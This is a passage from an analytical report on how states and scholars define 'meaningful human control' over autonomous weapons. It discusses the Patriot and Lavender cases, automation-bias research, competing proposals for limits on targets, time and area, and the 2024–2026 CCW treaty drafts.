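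Wood argues the opposite, that a weapon can be under meaningful human control even if nobody can supervise it or call it back. Soldiers already use such weapons, including anti-tank mines, long-range artillery and missiles that guide themselves after launch. Wood compares an autonomous weapon to a thermostat, which adjusts the heating with no understanding of why anyone wants the room warm. If the room is too cold for a sick visitor, that is due to the owner's forgetfulness, and the thermostat was still under control. For Wood, control means setting the rules the weapon follows, including its targets, area and hours. The longer the time and distance between launch and impact, the more precautions the user must take. Wood excludes weapons that keep learning during use, and assumes that states act in good faith.

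The comparison with mines and missiles is a convincing answer to anyone who demands constant supervision. But Wood also holds that a person who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun, though not over where the bullets land, and uses that control negligently. If so, a treaty requiring meaningful control would permit blind firing, and other rules would have to forbid it. In Varella's record of the May 2025 meeting, the ICRC asked for control over a weapon's effects, which the blind shooter lacks. Wood anticipates this objection and argues that if control had to extend to effects, wind would undermine it too. But a marksman can allow for wind and is left with only a small uncertainty about where the bullet will land, while the blind shooter has no idea.

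The facts behind an attack go out of date at different speeds. The shape of a tank stays the same for years, so engineers can safely decide what the weapon looks for. Whether farmers work at night depends on the season, so planners have to check. Whether a family is next to the tank can change in a minute. Earlier decisions can therefore be enough if limits on area and time stop the weapon before the facts behind those decisions are likely to change. That might allow several hours over a stretch of empty sea, a few minutes over a field, and no time over a village.

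Proportionality rules out relying on design alone, because designers know nothing about the civilians or the military advantage in a particular attack, but it does not require somebody to watch every weapon until impact. India's view that states can meet the requirement through prior decisions is defensible only if those decisions must always include recent mission planning, however good the programming is.

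Roorda (2015), an early defender of autonomous weapons, concluded in *NATO's Targeting Process* that states could lawfully use weapons without direct human input in many situations, provided that people still decided when and how to use them given the conditions at the time. By contrast, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) called a Dutch proposal, in which commanders exercise control at the planning stage, overly permissive. They also doubted that any single formula could suit every weapon and every use.

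Human Rights Watch also questioned whether armies would keep to limits on area and time. Supporters of cluster munitions often said the weapons would be safe to use against tanks in a desert, but once states had them, they repeatedly used them in cities and towns. Limits on area and time may still work, but anyone who relies on them has to explain what will keep them in place during a war that is going badly.

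At the same meeting, Germany, Australia and France took positions between Wood's and Human Rights Watch's, and all three said that direct control is not always necessary. Germany expected people to exercise control mostly before the weapon selects and engages a target. Australia said that the law does not necessarily require control during selection and engagement. France wanted people to exercise control during development and programming, and to set limits on time, space and objectives according to the situation. It added that operators must be able to monitor the weapon's reliability during deployment and, in some situations, to deactivate it where feasible.

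Australia could presumably accept the tank hunter for a short mission over a small area that the planners had just checked. France could hardly accept it without a radio link, because nobody could monitor it. Austria went further than all three and insisted on control in both the development and engagement phases, though it accepted that the control could be indirect.

The Lieber Institute's article on the American position describes an easier case, in which a destroyer in the Red Sea launches a loitering munition towards a suspected hostile vessel. The munition identifies and tracks the vessel, but an operator must exercise judgement before authorising the attack. Human Rights Watch could accept that arrangement in principle. The operator's approval could still be a formality, depending on what the operator knows and has time to do.

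### When a person has the last word

On 2 April 2003, two US Navy F/A-18 fighters were returning from a bombing mission over Baghdad. An early-warning aircraft had tracked them as friendly. A Patriot air-defence system in central Iraq, which was also tracking them, misclassified the leading fighter as a ballistic missile heading for the area the battery was defending. The operator ordered the launchers into operating mode, and a few seconds later the system automatically fired a missile that killed the pilot.

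A person had activated the weapon moments before it fired, which would have satisfied a rule that required only human activation. But the operator had not examined the information about the track or monitored the data that marked the aircraft as friendly. CNA lists several earlier points at which people could have prevented the accident. Planners had put the battery in that area without setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft. Army training and doctrine did not emphasise comparing the battery's own data with other sources. The crew also did not consult higher headquarters, which might have had better information.

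The case supports both sides. Better planning might have kept the fighters out of danger. A proper look at the screen, where the information was available, might also have saved the pilot.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested for it in about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. An algorithm or a human analyst then offered an answer, which was randomly right or wrong, and participants could change their own. They changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Those who had done better in the practice rounds changed their answers less often.

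In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey aged 25 or under who had attended university. The cadets changed their answers in 14% of the rounds with advice, compared with 23% for the public. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, while this difference hardly affected the public. Kahn and colleagues conclude that military education may help people trust machines to the right degree, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it.

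A simpler explanation for part of the difference is that the cadets were better at the task, so they had less reason to take advice. In the practice rounds, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified only 52%, hardly better than guessing. Changing an answer is also not a mistake if the advice is right, and a student filling in a survey may respond differently from an officer at the end of a night shift. Still, the cadets' response to information about testing suggests that what people learn before an operation can affect how well they exercise judgment during it.

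Kahn and colleagues also cite a review of earlier research in which people made more errors of this kind when the machine was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. A more consistently accurate weapon could therefore lead its human supervisor to make more of these errors. People also make the opposite mistake. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew had rejected their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

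The best-known report of human approval in name only concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that recommends people as targets. It is not an autonomous weapon, because it does not attack anyone. Officers authorise the strikes and the air force carries them out. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. Some of them said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

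The often-repeated figure of 20 seconds comes from one of these officers, whom Abraham calls B. According to B., officers only checked that a supposed junior militant was a man, and hearing a voice could be enough. B. reported spending about 20 seconds on each person at this stage and having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The expected harm to civilians still had to be assessed afterwards. The Lieber Institute's article goes beyond B.'s account by presenting 20 seconds as the time operators in general spent on each target before authorising a strike.

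Abraham's sources also said the army had manually checked a sample of several hundred of Lavender's recommendations and found about 90% of them correct. If that rate had held for all 37,000 people, Lavender would have marked about 3,700 wrongly. The real number would also depend on the score at which someone counted as a militant, which B. said officers lowered on days when they ran short of targets. Checking that the target was male would not have caught the error if Lavender had marked a man because he was using a militant's old phone.

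The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a statement in The Guardian, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The IDF described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army may attack, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders accepted. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that outsiders cannot fully check the claims without access to the IDF's systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

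The 20-second figure is therefore one officer's disputed testimony about one step of the process, and cannot show how long Israeli officers usually took. The rest of Abraham's report may matter more here because, if the sources are right, the important decisions came before any officer looked at a name. Commanders accepted the error rate found in the sample, and the people who trained Lavender included civil defence workers among its examples of Hamas operatives. The army also set a limit in advance of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a strike on a junior militant, instead of weighing each case separately. The IDF says that it assesses every strike individually.

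A life-cycle approach would reveal these decisions, which a rule about the final approval might miss. But a fixed number of acceptable deaths is also a decision made in advance, and an extreme example of what worries Human Rights Watch. According to the sources, it replaced the proportionality judgement that someone should have made for each attack. Sometimes the bomb hit a house when the intended target was not there, because nobody had verified the target's presence in real time.

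### Whether the phrase leaves out the earlier stages

Article 36's April 2016 list already included much of the life-cycle view, because two of its elements, predictable technology and accurate information, depend mostly on designers, testers and planners. Article 36 originated the phrase "meaningful human control", and its list is inconsistent with the American objection that the phrase leaves these people out.

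The objection fits some other uses of the phrase better. The words "over individual attacks" focus on the end of the process, as does the demand that a person start each attack by a positive action. Wood takes Article 36 to require direct control of every attack, which would rule out even anti-missile guns. Trabucco likewise objects that a weapon loses the advantage of autonomy if a person has to authorise every engagement. But Article 36 accepted the sensor-fused shell. Firing the shell can be the positive action, and even then most of the control is exercised at earlier stages.

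The gap therefore comes mainly from narrow readings of the phrase, though the phrase alone does not close it. A state could agree that its officers need meaningful control without ever requiring its engineers to build weapons that allow it. To close the gap, the treaty would have to specify which duties apply before an attack, but the drafters removed the words "design and development" from the 2026 text. A government that wants these words left out has little basis for objecting that the standard ignores the early stages.

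The American distinction between judgement and control is useful because the two can happen at different times. Engineers and planners can set controls in advance by limiting where the munition flies and for how long. But people can judge whether a particular attack is worth the harm to civilians only once they know the situation. A standard that covers every stage therefore still needs to treat the launch differently from the rest.

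### Who answers when many people share the duty

Trabucco applies the term "many hands problem" to autonomous weapons because so many people help make and use them that it is hard to say who is responsible when one fails. After the death of the harvester's driver, the engineers can say they met the ministry's requirements. The testers reported the weapon's weakness, the officials bought it on the basis of that report, the planners followed the manual, and the crew followed the plan. A treaty that merely told states to ensure human control throughout the life cycle would give all these people a shared duty without assigning any of them a definite task.

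According to the Lieber Institute's article, the United States holds that accountability remains with commanders, operators and those who design or approve the systems. This is correct but incomplete, because a list of everyone involved does not establish who should have prevented a particular death.

Separate duties would make this easier. Engineers would answer for whether the munition works as they described it, testers for reporting its mistakes, and planners for checking the area. Good work by one group would not excuse a failure by another. The planners in the example relied on two-month-old observations, and the duty of precaution in Article 57 covers planners, so an investigator should start with them. If the testers had seen the munition attack a combine harvester at night and left that out of their report, the planners might have a good defence. An investigator could tell which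 group had failed only if each had kept a record of what it told the next.

In the Patriot case, the operator overlooked information that could have saved the pilot, but army training had not emphasised looking for it. Investigators can find fault with both the operator and the training. Blaming only the operator would have left the next crew with the same training, and operators would have learned that they need not look if the training had taken all the blame.

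In some accidents, nobody will have been careless enough to deserve punishment. But the parties to a treaty are states, and a state can be held responsible for a failure at any stage even if no one identifies a guilty officer. Assigning responsibility is harder when one state designs the munition and another buys it. The buyer must do its own legal review but may never see the training data, and the manufacturer will not know where the buyer plans to use the weapon. The buyer's best chance to demand the test results is therefore during acquisition, because it has much less bargaining power after the purchase.

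## Proposals for making the standard precise

A good definition of meaningful human control would give the same answer to two officers from different states that had both promised to keep such control, if each wanted to launch a Harpy to search for enemy radars for two hours over farmland where a few families still live. Cook (2019), in *Taming Killer Robots*, writes that a Harpy can search for up to two and a half hours and that nobody controls it during that time. The definition would also apply to the engineers who designed the weapon and the officials who bought it, since the United States and India object that the phrase overlooks such people.

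### Limits on targets, time and place

One way to make the standard precise is to list what users may and may not do. The most complete list is in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), an updated edition of a position paper from October 2025. The ICRC reasons that people who activate an autonomous weapon do not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, so they must judge beforehand whether every strike it might make would be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. They must also allow for changes they could reasonably foresee. They can do this only if the number of possible outcomes is small, and the listed limits are meant to keep it small.

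The ICRC would ban weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, which probably includes weapons that keep learning after activation. It would also ban weapons designed or used to target people. All other autonomous weapons would have to stay within these limits:

- Targets. The weapon may attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars.
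- Area and duration. The user must limit where and for how long the weapon operates.
- Scale. The user must limit the number of strikes.
- Situation. The weapon may operate only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- Supervision. As far as feasible, a person must be able to supervise the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off. Where this is not feasible, the weapon needs an effective way to destroy or neutralise itself.

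The words "by nature" matter because a tank remains a military object, whereas a lorry that an army borrows to take soldiers to the front is a lawful target only while it does so. An hour later the lorry may be full of fleeing civilians, and a weapon that identifies it by shape would strike it in either case.

The ICRC also takes the view that each time an autonomous weapon selects and strikes something, that is a separate attack, which began when a person activated the weapon. Article 36 had feared that a commander could make one legal assessment for a whole operation, but the ICRC's view would rule this out.

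Both Harpy officers would have to call off the flight because there are civilians in the area, even though a military radar is a permitted target. If they moved the flight to an empty stretch of sea, they might disagree about whether it lasted too long or covered too large an area, because the ICRC does not give limits in hours or square kilometres. They might also disagree about supervision. One state could say that a radio link is not feasible because the enemy would jam it, while the other could say that the link would work most of the time.

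Weapons treaties have set numerical limits before, including a time limit on uncontrolled weapons. The ICRC cites the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which exempts some weapons with fewer than ten explosive submunitions if each one detects and engages a single target object and can destroy and deactivate itself. It also cites a 1907 convention that required some naval mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them, within an hour at most for unanchored mines.

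A list of bans and limits can support the idea of human control rather than replace it. In a paper for governments, the ICRC (2026) presents its list as the way to ensure that operators retain control and judgement over the use of force.

In a November 2025 paper on what India's position should be, the Takshashila Institution also proposed limits on time and space, but it wanted to change the definition of autonomous weapons first. Most definitions cover only weapons that engage a target with no human involvement. The institution thinks governments like this definition because it makes any weapon with less autonomy acceptable, and a state can escape the rules by having somebody authorise the final step. It wants India to define the weapons by their ability to perform a range of functions autonomously, and to make human control a condition of using them.

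The Takshashila Institution's definition would almost reverse the Indian government's approach, which would exempt Phalanx because a crew monitors it. Under the Institution's definition, the rules would apply to Phalanx, and the crew would help make its use acceptable.

The Takshashila Institution proposes giving weapons less autonomy the longer they can loiter, or wait near a target area. Weapons that can loiter for a prolonged period would have no autonomy in engaging targets. Weapons that can barely loiter could navigate and identify targets by themselves, but a designated operator would have to control the lethal engagement. The Institution also proposes separate rules for land, sea and air. On land, for instance, an operator would have to confirm the target and check for surrender.

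Neither officer could launch the Harpy under these rules, assuming two hours counts as "prolonged", a term the paper does not define. The paper is also unclear about whether a state may own such a weapon. Its risk table lists fully autonomous lethal weapons under "unacceptable risk", but the text argues that a complete ban is probably impossible and proposes guidelines instead.

### Levels of control

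A single rule for all weapons tends to be too strict for a ship's gun or too lax for a Harpy. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, therefore grade the control that each weapon and use requires. They adapt a scale by the computer scientist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
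3. A program selects the target and a person must approve the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can stop it.
5. A program selects and attacks targets according to goals that people set earlier, without further human involvement.

Every weapon would need level 1 or 2 unless states had agreed on an exception for that type of weapon and use. Negotiators would consider the mission, its location and how the weapon works. Level 3 could be enough for a target that planners have already chosen, because the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. It could also be enough on the high seas or in a desert without civilians. Level 4 would be acceptable only for purely defensive weapons such as Phalanx. There would be strong reason to insist on level 1 or 2 for weapons that loiter, learn or operate in a swarm.

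A Harpy loiters and operates at level 5, so neither officer would be allowed to launch it, even over the sea. That answer is clear, but Israel, which makes the Harpy, would be unlikely to accept it.

Other weapons are harder to place on the scale. One example is a salvo of missiles that divide a line of enemy tanks among themselves after an operator has identified the line. Amoroso and Tamburrini place this at level 1 because the operator chose that particular line of tanks, although it looks like level 5 because each missile picks its own tank. They would not allow an exception for the British Brimstone missile when it searches a designated box for targets, though they call this a borderline case. They report that the rules of engagement in Afghanistan did not permit an earlier Brimstone that worked only autonomously, and that the Royal Air Force had the missile modified so that a person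 could select the target with a laser.

The level therefore depends partly on which decision one looks at. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, makes a similar criticism of the popular phrase "human in the loop". A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop for driving the car but "on the loop" for keeping a safe distance from the car in front, which the driver only monitors. DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to stop using this language and adopt meaningful human control as its standard for AI in targeting.

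The exception for defensive weapons could also cause disputes. Cook imagines a system that fires at the enemy's missile launchers instead of the missiles, fires before a launch that seems imminent, or guards a disputed stretch of sea. A government could describe each of these as defence. Negotiators could avoid most of these disputes by naming the permitted targets, such as incoming shells and missiles, as well as the purpose.

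Amoroso and Tamburrini would also have the treaty impose duties on designers and trainers. Designers would have to give operators understandable information about what the machine has processed and why it suggests or takes an action. Trainers would have to warn operators about automation bias and about conditions in which the weapon performs badly. When Amoroso and Tamburrini wrote the report, most systems based on deep neural networks could not provide such explanations, so weapons that relied on them would not have met the requirement for designers.

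### Tests for commanders and lawyers

Some proposals leave the answer to a person who knows the facts, but specify what that person must consider. Miller borrows from command responsibility, the doctrine that commanders are liable for their forces' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and did not take necessary and reasonable measures. Miller defines meaningful human control as the control that commanders need to meet their responsibilities. A weapon's design must allow them to do three things:

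- understand what the weapon can and cannot do, and explain it to their forces;
- limit at least the time and the area in which it operates;
- find out why it did something unexpected.

How much control a commander needs depends on the weapon's test results. Miller gives the example of a weapon that hunts tanks along main roads and mistakes other vehicles for tanks slightly more often than a person would. The commander can keep it on stretches of road far from towns, use it when there is little civilian traffic, and set up roadblocks. Closer to a town, the commander may also have to mark hospitals and crowded districts as areas where it must not fire. If it cannot reliably tell tanks from civilian vehicles in the streets, a person has to supervise it or approve its targets. The commander should then be able to decide beforehand whether it stops attacking if the enemy jams its link to that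 person.

The duty to investigate is the most original part of this proposal. A commander may be blameless the first time a well-tested weapon does something nobody could have foreseen, but not if it keeps happening and nobody tries to prevent it. If investigators cannot explain the software's behaviour, Miller thinks commanders will probably have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it. An army therefore has good reason not to buy a weapon whose behaviour it cannot explain.

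The legal analogy is imperfect, because command responsibility depends on a crime by a subordinate and a weapon cannot commit one. But armies and courts know the doctrine well, and it may be enough as a model for what commanders should be able to do. Under that model, the Harpy officers could each limit the time and area, read the test results and still disagree about what was reasonable.

Horowitz and Scharre looked for the components of control in the way armed forces already use weapons. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers. In 2015 at least 30 countries had defensive systems like Phalanx that fire without a person approving each shot. Horowitz and Scharre thought states would reject any definition that outlawed such weapons, and proposed three components:

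- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
- The weapon's design and testing, and the operators' training, ensure effective control over its use.

Crootof objects that states would argue about the word "sufficient". That is only partly fair to this proposal, under which information is sufficient if it allows a person to judge whether the attack is lawful. Still, both Harpy officers could know about the families on the farmland and disagree about whether they knew enough to launch.

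Cook, a US Air Force lawyer, wanted a test that lawyers could use when they review a weapon, both during development and before deployment. They would consider:

- Time. How long after people lose the ability to abort or divert the weapon might it still strike something?
- Geography. How large is the area in which it might strike, and what is there?
- Discernment. How well can the weapon tell one object from another, and how much must it establish before it strikes?

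The lawyers weigh these factors together, so a weapon that does badly on one or two must do well on the rest. An anti-personnel landmine may explode decades after soldiers bury it, and it cannot tell a soldier from a child or an animal. Cook expects it to fail the assessment unless the army uses it only where there are no civilians and removes it promptly. An American AMRAAM air-to-air missile does much better, because it flies for only a few minutes and follows the aircraft the pilot chose. A planned American vessel for hunting submarines, which could operate for 90 days without human contact, falls in between. Its designers could improve its assessment by making it contact an operator regularly, patrol a smaller area or look for a narrower range of targets.

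Two states would probably agree that the missile is under more control than the vessel, and the vessel under more control than the mine. But they might disagree on whether the vessel passes, because Cook does not set a pass mark. They could also disagree about the Harpy. Its two hours are short compared with 90 days, and it can recognise a radar signal, but a lawyer who cared mostly about the families would fail it. Cook admits that states would exploit this grey area, but replies that proportionality is equally nebulous and that lawyers are used to weighing several factors.

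### Explanatory notes, annexes and shared practice

States could also keep the phrase and explain it elsewhere, as South Korea was willing to do in May 2025. The explanation could go in a footnote, an annex of good practice or a separate note. A footnote or annex would be part of the treaty, but a note that the chair wrote and the parties never adopted would only be part of the negotiating record, which carries less legal weight.

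The CCW's amended protocol on landmines already has a technical annex, and Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest one to detail the explanations a weapon must provide to its operator. An annex could also contain worked cases. States might agree, for example, that a supervised Phalanx meets the standard but a Harpy over a village does not. Even a few cases would help reduce ambiguity, because governments would discover where their ideas of control differ when they tried to agree on the answers.

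Legal reviews and national practice are a less formal way to make "meaningful human control" more precise. According to the ICRC, reviewers must understand a weapon well enough to anticipate how it will behave in its normal or expected use, and must review it again if a software change affects how it selects or attacks targets. A rigorous review should already lead a state to impose many of the limits the ICRC wants. But states disagree about which limits existing law requires, so two careful reviews could produce different results. The ICRC does not consider reviews a substitute for international limits.

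A precise standard could build on some common practice. The ICRC reports that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and that a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time. Landmines are the main exception. Cook and DiNapoli think the Pentagon already applies something close to meaningful human control, though not under that name. They and Miller, all American military lawyers expressing their own views, see some use in the phrase even though their government rejects it.

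State practice can only produce a shared meaning if other states can see it. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require states to tell each other which weapons they exempt from the strict default, and on what grounds. They also take up a suggestion that states keep records of each engagement and let a treaty organisation request them if it has enough evidence to suspect a violation. Armed forces would probably resist this proposal more than any definition of meaningful human control.

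### How the proposals compare

The table applies the same two questions to each proposal.

| Proposal | Would both Harpy officers get the same answer? | Does it reach development and acquisition? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on targets, area, duration and scale | Yes over the farmland; perhaps not over empty sea | Development, through bans and design requirements; acquisition only indirectly |
| Definition and limits proposed for India | Yes, if both consider two hours "prolonged" | Partly; a weapon's endurance and payload determine the rules, but most duties concern use |
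| Levels of control with a strict default | Yes, both must refuse | Development, through duties on design; acquisition only indirectly |
| Command responsibility | Not reliably | Yes, though mostly through what commanders need from a weapon |
| Components of control | Not reliably | Development and testing, but not acquisition directly |
| Time, geography and discernment | They would rank weapons alike but might set different pass marks | Yes, through reviews during development and before deployment |
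| Note or annex | Only if it covers a similar case | Only if the drafters include those stages |
| Legal reviews and shared practice | Not at first, and perhaps never if reviews stay secret | Yes, both |

The proposals that give the clearest answers on the Harpy would forbid the flight. It is easier to agree that a weapon without a radio link may not search over people's homes than to agree on when it may search elsewhere. The limits concerning targets and civilians are also clearer than those on time and area, which nearly every proposal includes in some form. No proposal gives a number, probably because how long a weapon can safely search depends so much on the place. States could set separate limits for sea, desert and farmland, but they would then have to decide what counts as farmland.

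Most proposals are weakest on acquisition. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a legal review when a state acquires a weapon as well as when it develops one. But under Cook's test, a state that buys a finished weapon abroad might not apply the three factors until it has paid for the weapon and is about to deploy it. A treaty could fix this quite easily by requiring the review before the state signs the contract.

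The entry for command responsibility somewhat overstates what the doctrine covers. Miller's requirements would affect what engineers build and what an army is willing to buy, but the doctrine places duties on commanders and their civilian superiors, not on manufacturers.

### What precision costs

Precise rules create loopholes. If a treaty limited each flight to 30 minutes, an army could launch a new Harpy loitering munition every half hour, all day, with an officer repeating the same order each time. The Takshashila Institution sees a similar loophole in most definitions.

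The usual remedy is to keep a general requirement alongside the specific rules. Amoroso and Tamburrini would begin the treaty with a duty of meaningful human control over all weapons, followed by the details. The ICRC likewise wants its limits to supplement existing law, not replace it. The army that launches Harpies every half hour would then comply with the time limit but could still breach the general duty. This brings the vague phrase back, but far fewer cases depend on it because the specific rules settle the ordinary ones.

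Precise rules can also become obsolete. The United States made this argument in 2018 against codifying best practices, and Miller's tank-hunting weapon illustrates the concern. If tests showed that the weapon made far fewer mistakes than people, it might be the safest way to destroy a tank near a village. A rule that kept the weapon away from all civilians could then lead an army to use artillery instead and kill more civilians.

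This problem affects the ICRC's limits less than it would affect a list of technical practices, because the limits mostly concern the target and the surroundings. Whether a family lives in a farmhouse does not depend on the state of technology. But that does not help with a weapon that is safer to use near the farmhouse. The strict default with exceptions handles this case better, because states can add an exception when test results justify it. Until they do, the rule is too strict rather than too lax, and the governments that want the weapon have a reason to update it. However, in a body that works by consensus, one government could block an exception that would save lives.

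States can revise treaties, but only slowly. They agreed on rules for landmines in 1980 and tightened them in 1996, and most of these states banned anti-personnel mines altogether in 1997. The ICRC argues that waiting is also risky. Bans on certain exploding bullets in 1868 and on blinding lasers in 1995 worked well because armies had not yet used these weapons in battle. If a government waits for the technology to settle, its army may already depend on it by then.

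The main drawback of precision may be that it makes agreement harder. A government can accept "meaningful human control" without knowing which of its weapons the phrase would forbid, but it can see this immediately from a list of permitted targets. Earlier versions of the chair's draft restricted autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, but the 2026 version does not. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked states to restore the limit with the line "That the use of LAWS is restricted to military objectives by nature". This was one of the clearest limits proposed. The ICRC nevertheless called the draft "a strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations, so it was willing to start with a less precise text and strengthen it later.

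Precision can sometimes make agreement easier. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that some opposition to a general requirement comes from fear that it would outlaw weapons like Phalanx, which an agreed exception would remove. Such an exception could persuade a government that wants to protect a particular weapon, but it would do little to persuade one that objects to common limits in principle, as India seemed to when it asked for softer wording on targets, duration and area.

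A vague text also only postpones the disagreement. The two Harpy officers would still disagree, and they would discover this after one of them had launched. Amoroso and Tamburrini think that if the states in the CCW cannot agree on anything more definite, some may negotiate elsewhere, as states did over anti-personnel mines. A smaller group could probably write much more precise rules, but the states that most want to use Harpies could stay out.

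## How the wording fared in the United Nations talks, 2024 to 2026

In September 2026 the states in the CCW's Group adopted a report affirming that compliance with the law requires control and human judgement over autonomous weapons. But they dropped several measures that would have specified what this involves for officers and engineers. Comparing the adopted text with the dropped measures helps to test whether governments objected to a vague standard or to a binding one.

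### The drafts from November 2024 to July 2026

The chair, Robert in den Bosch, based the first rolling text on proposals states made in 2024. The version that states took into 2025 is dated 26 November 2024 in Reaching Critical Will's online archive, *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. Later versions changed the wording, its place in the text and the measures attached to it.

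| Version | Wording | Where it stands | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 November 2024 | A specified kind of human control and judgement | In a ban on weapons that operate without it | In the draft that states discussed in March 2025: limits on types of targets, duration, area and scale |
| 12 May 2025 | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | In the part on existing law | Several, including a restriction to military objectives by nature |
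| 18 December 2025 | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | In the part on rules specific to autonomous weapons, and again in the part on the life cycle | Five |
| 5 June and 7 July 2026 | Human judgement and control | In paragraph 36 | Four, lettered (a) to (d) |
| Report of September 2026 | Control and human judgement | Among the agreed elements | Some of the earlier ones |

In December 2025, the phrase on human judgement and control moved from the second part of the draft to the third. Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, reports the chair's explanation that the second part covered existing obligations under IHL and the third covered obligations specific to autonomous weapons. The phrase moved because a state that accepted it in the second part would seem to accept that the law already required such judgement and control, a claim the United States denied. In the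 third part, it could be a new commitment. India had also asked in September for the term to move to the part on obligations.

The December version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), is detailed enough to compare with the American and Indian objections. States "should" ensure context-appropriate human judgement and control through five measures, among others:

- A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, a person assesses the legal obligations, and ethical considerations receive due regard.
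- Those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects, for instance by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements it can undertake by itself.
- The weapon cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning in real time.
- Users can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
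- The weapon operates within a defined perimeter and only against military objects.

These measures largely answer the complaint about imprecision. An officer who launched a Harpy would have had to consider the area, the time and the number of strikes, and would have needed a weapon that someone could switch off or that would destroy itself. The measures still set no numerical limits, and states could have argued about what "adequately" and "significantly" meant.

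The same draft also dealt with the complaint that the standard covers too little. It required states to take its rules and measures into account in design, development and use, and a separate paragraph asked them to ensure human judgement and control throughout a weapon's life cycle.

Some campaigners were flexible about the term. In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked for a ban on weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control, but would have accepted the chair's phrase instead. It thought the description of the required control mattered more than the name.

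When the Group met in March 2026, the United States was less flexible about the term and rejected "human control". Some delegations argued that such concepts do not appear in existing international humanitarian law. Pakistan replied that states should ask whether a safeguard can meet the challenges of this century rather than whether its wording appears in older law (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*).

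### Paragraph 36 and its four measures

In den Bosch circulated a new version on 5 June and put the same text into a draft report on 7 July, according to the United Nations transcript of the session's opening meeting. Paragraph 36 called for human judgement and control and attached four measures to it. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) summarises them as follows:

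- (a) A responsible chain of command oversees the weapon, so that a person can assess whether its use meets legal obligations and ethical considerations.
- (b) Users restrict the scale of the operation, the type of target, the time, the area and the number of engagements.
- (c) Only a person can change the weapon's targets and mission parameters.
- (d) Somebody can deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

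Measure (c) is meant for weapons that learn. Suppose an army sends out a Harpy-like weapon to find radars, and its software infers in flight that radio masts usually stand near radars. Under (c), it could not add masts to its target list unless a person agreed. The planners' judgement about the area would therefore still apply to the weapon flying over it.

The fifth measure from December (the defined perimeter and the restriction to military objects) had already been dropped. In its August working paper, the ICRC urged states to keep the detail in (a) to (d). It also wanted to keep paragraph 39(c), which required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Traceability and explainability would help investigators reconstruct how and why a weapon struck something.

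On 11 August the chair circulated further suggestions as a basis for compromise. They reversed the order of the main terms to "control and human judgment", made clear that people may exercise control directly or indirectly, moved the measures to a separate paragraph and dropped the number of engagements from (b). The main requirement omitted "context-appropriate", and another paragraph listed factors to consider instead. Cuba asked for the term to be restored.

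### The last session, 31 August to 4 September 2026

The chair had reversed the terms because some delegations found it unclear whether "human" applied to control in "human judgement and control". The drafters could have made this clear by writing "human judgement and human control", but the new order instead suggested that "human" applied only to judgement. Portugal objected that readers might think control no longer needed a person in the loop, according to the United Nations transcript for 1 September. Human Rights Watch wanted "human" before both words.

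The United States welcomed the new order, arguing that the Group had never agreed on "human control" and that armed forces have for decades built automated controls into weapons to carry out human judgements. Its technical point was reasonable, but the clearer wording was also more permissive.

Delegations also disagreed about how long a decision made before activation could remain sufficient. The chair's text allowed indirect control if people had determined that using the weapon would comply with IHL. Ireland feared that a single such decision could stand in for human judgement indefinitely. It proposed that people must remain able to give effect to their judgement throughout the operation, though this would not require constant direct control. An officer who could not call back a Harpy would have struggled to meet this requirement.

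The United States objected even to the chair's condition. It accepted that people must make certain judgements in good faith when they attack, but denied that the law requires a specific determination of compliance, and said that making one is not always possible. The chair's wording seems to have allowed a captain to make the determination once, when switching on a gun such as Phalanx. If so, the objection is weaker. It would be strong if the captain had to make a separate determination for every missile the gun shoots down.

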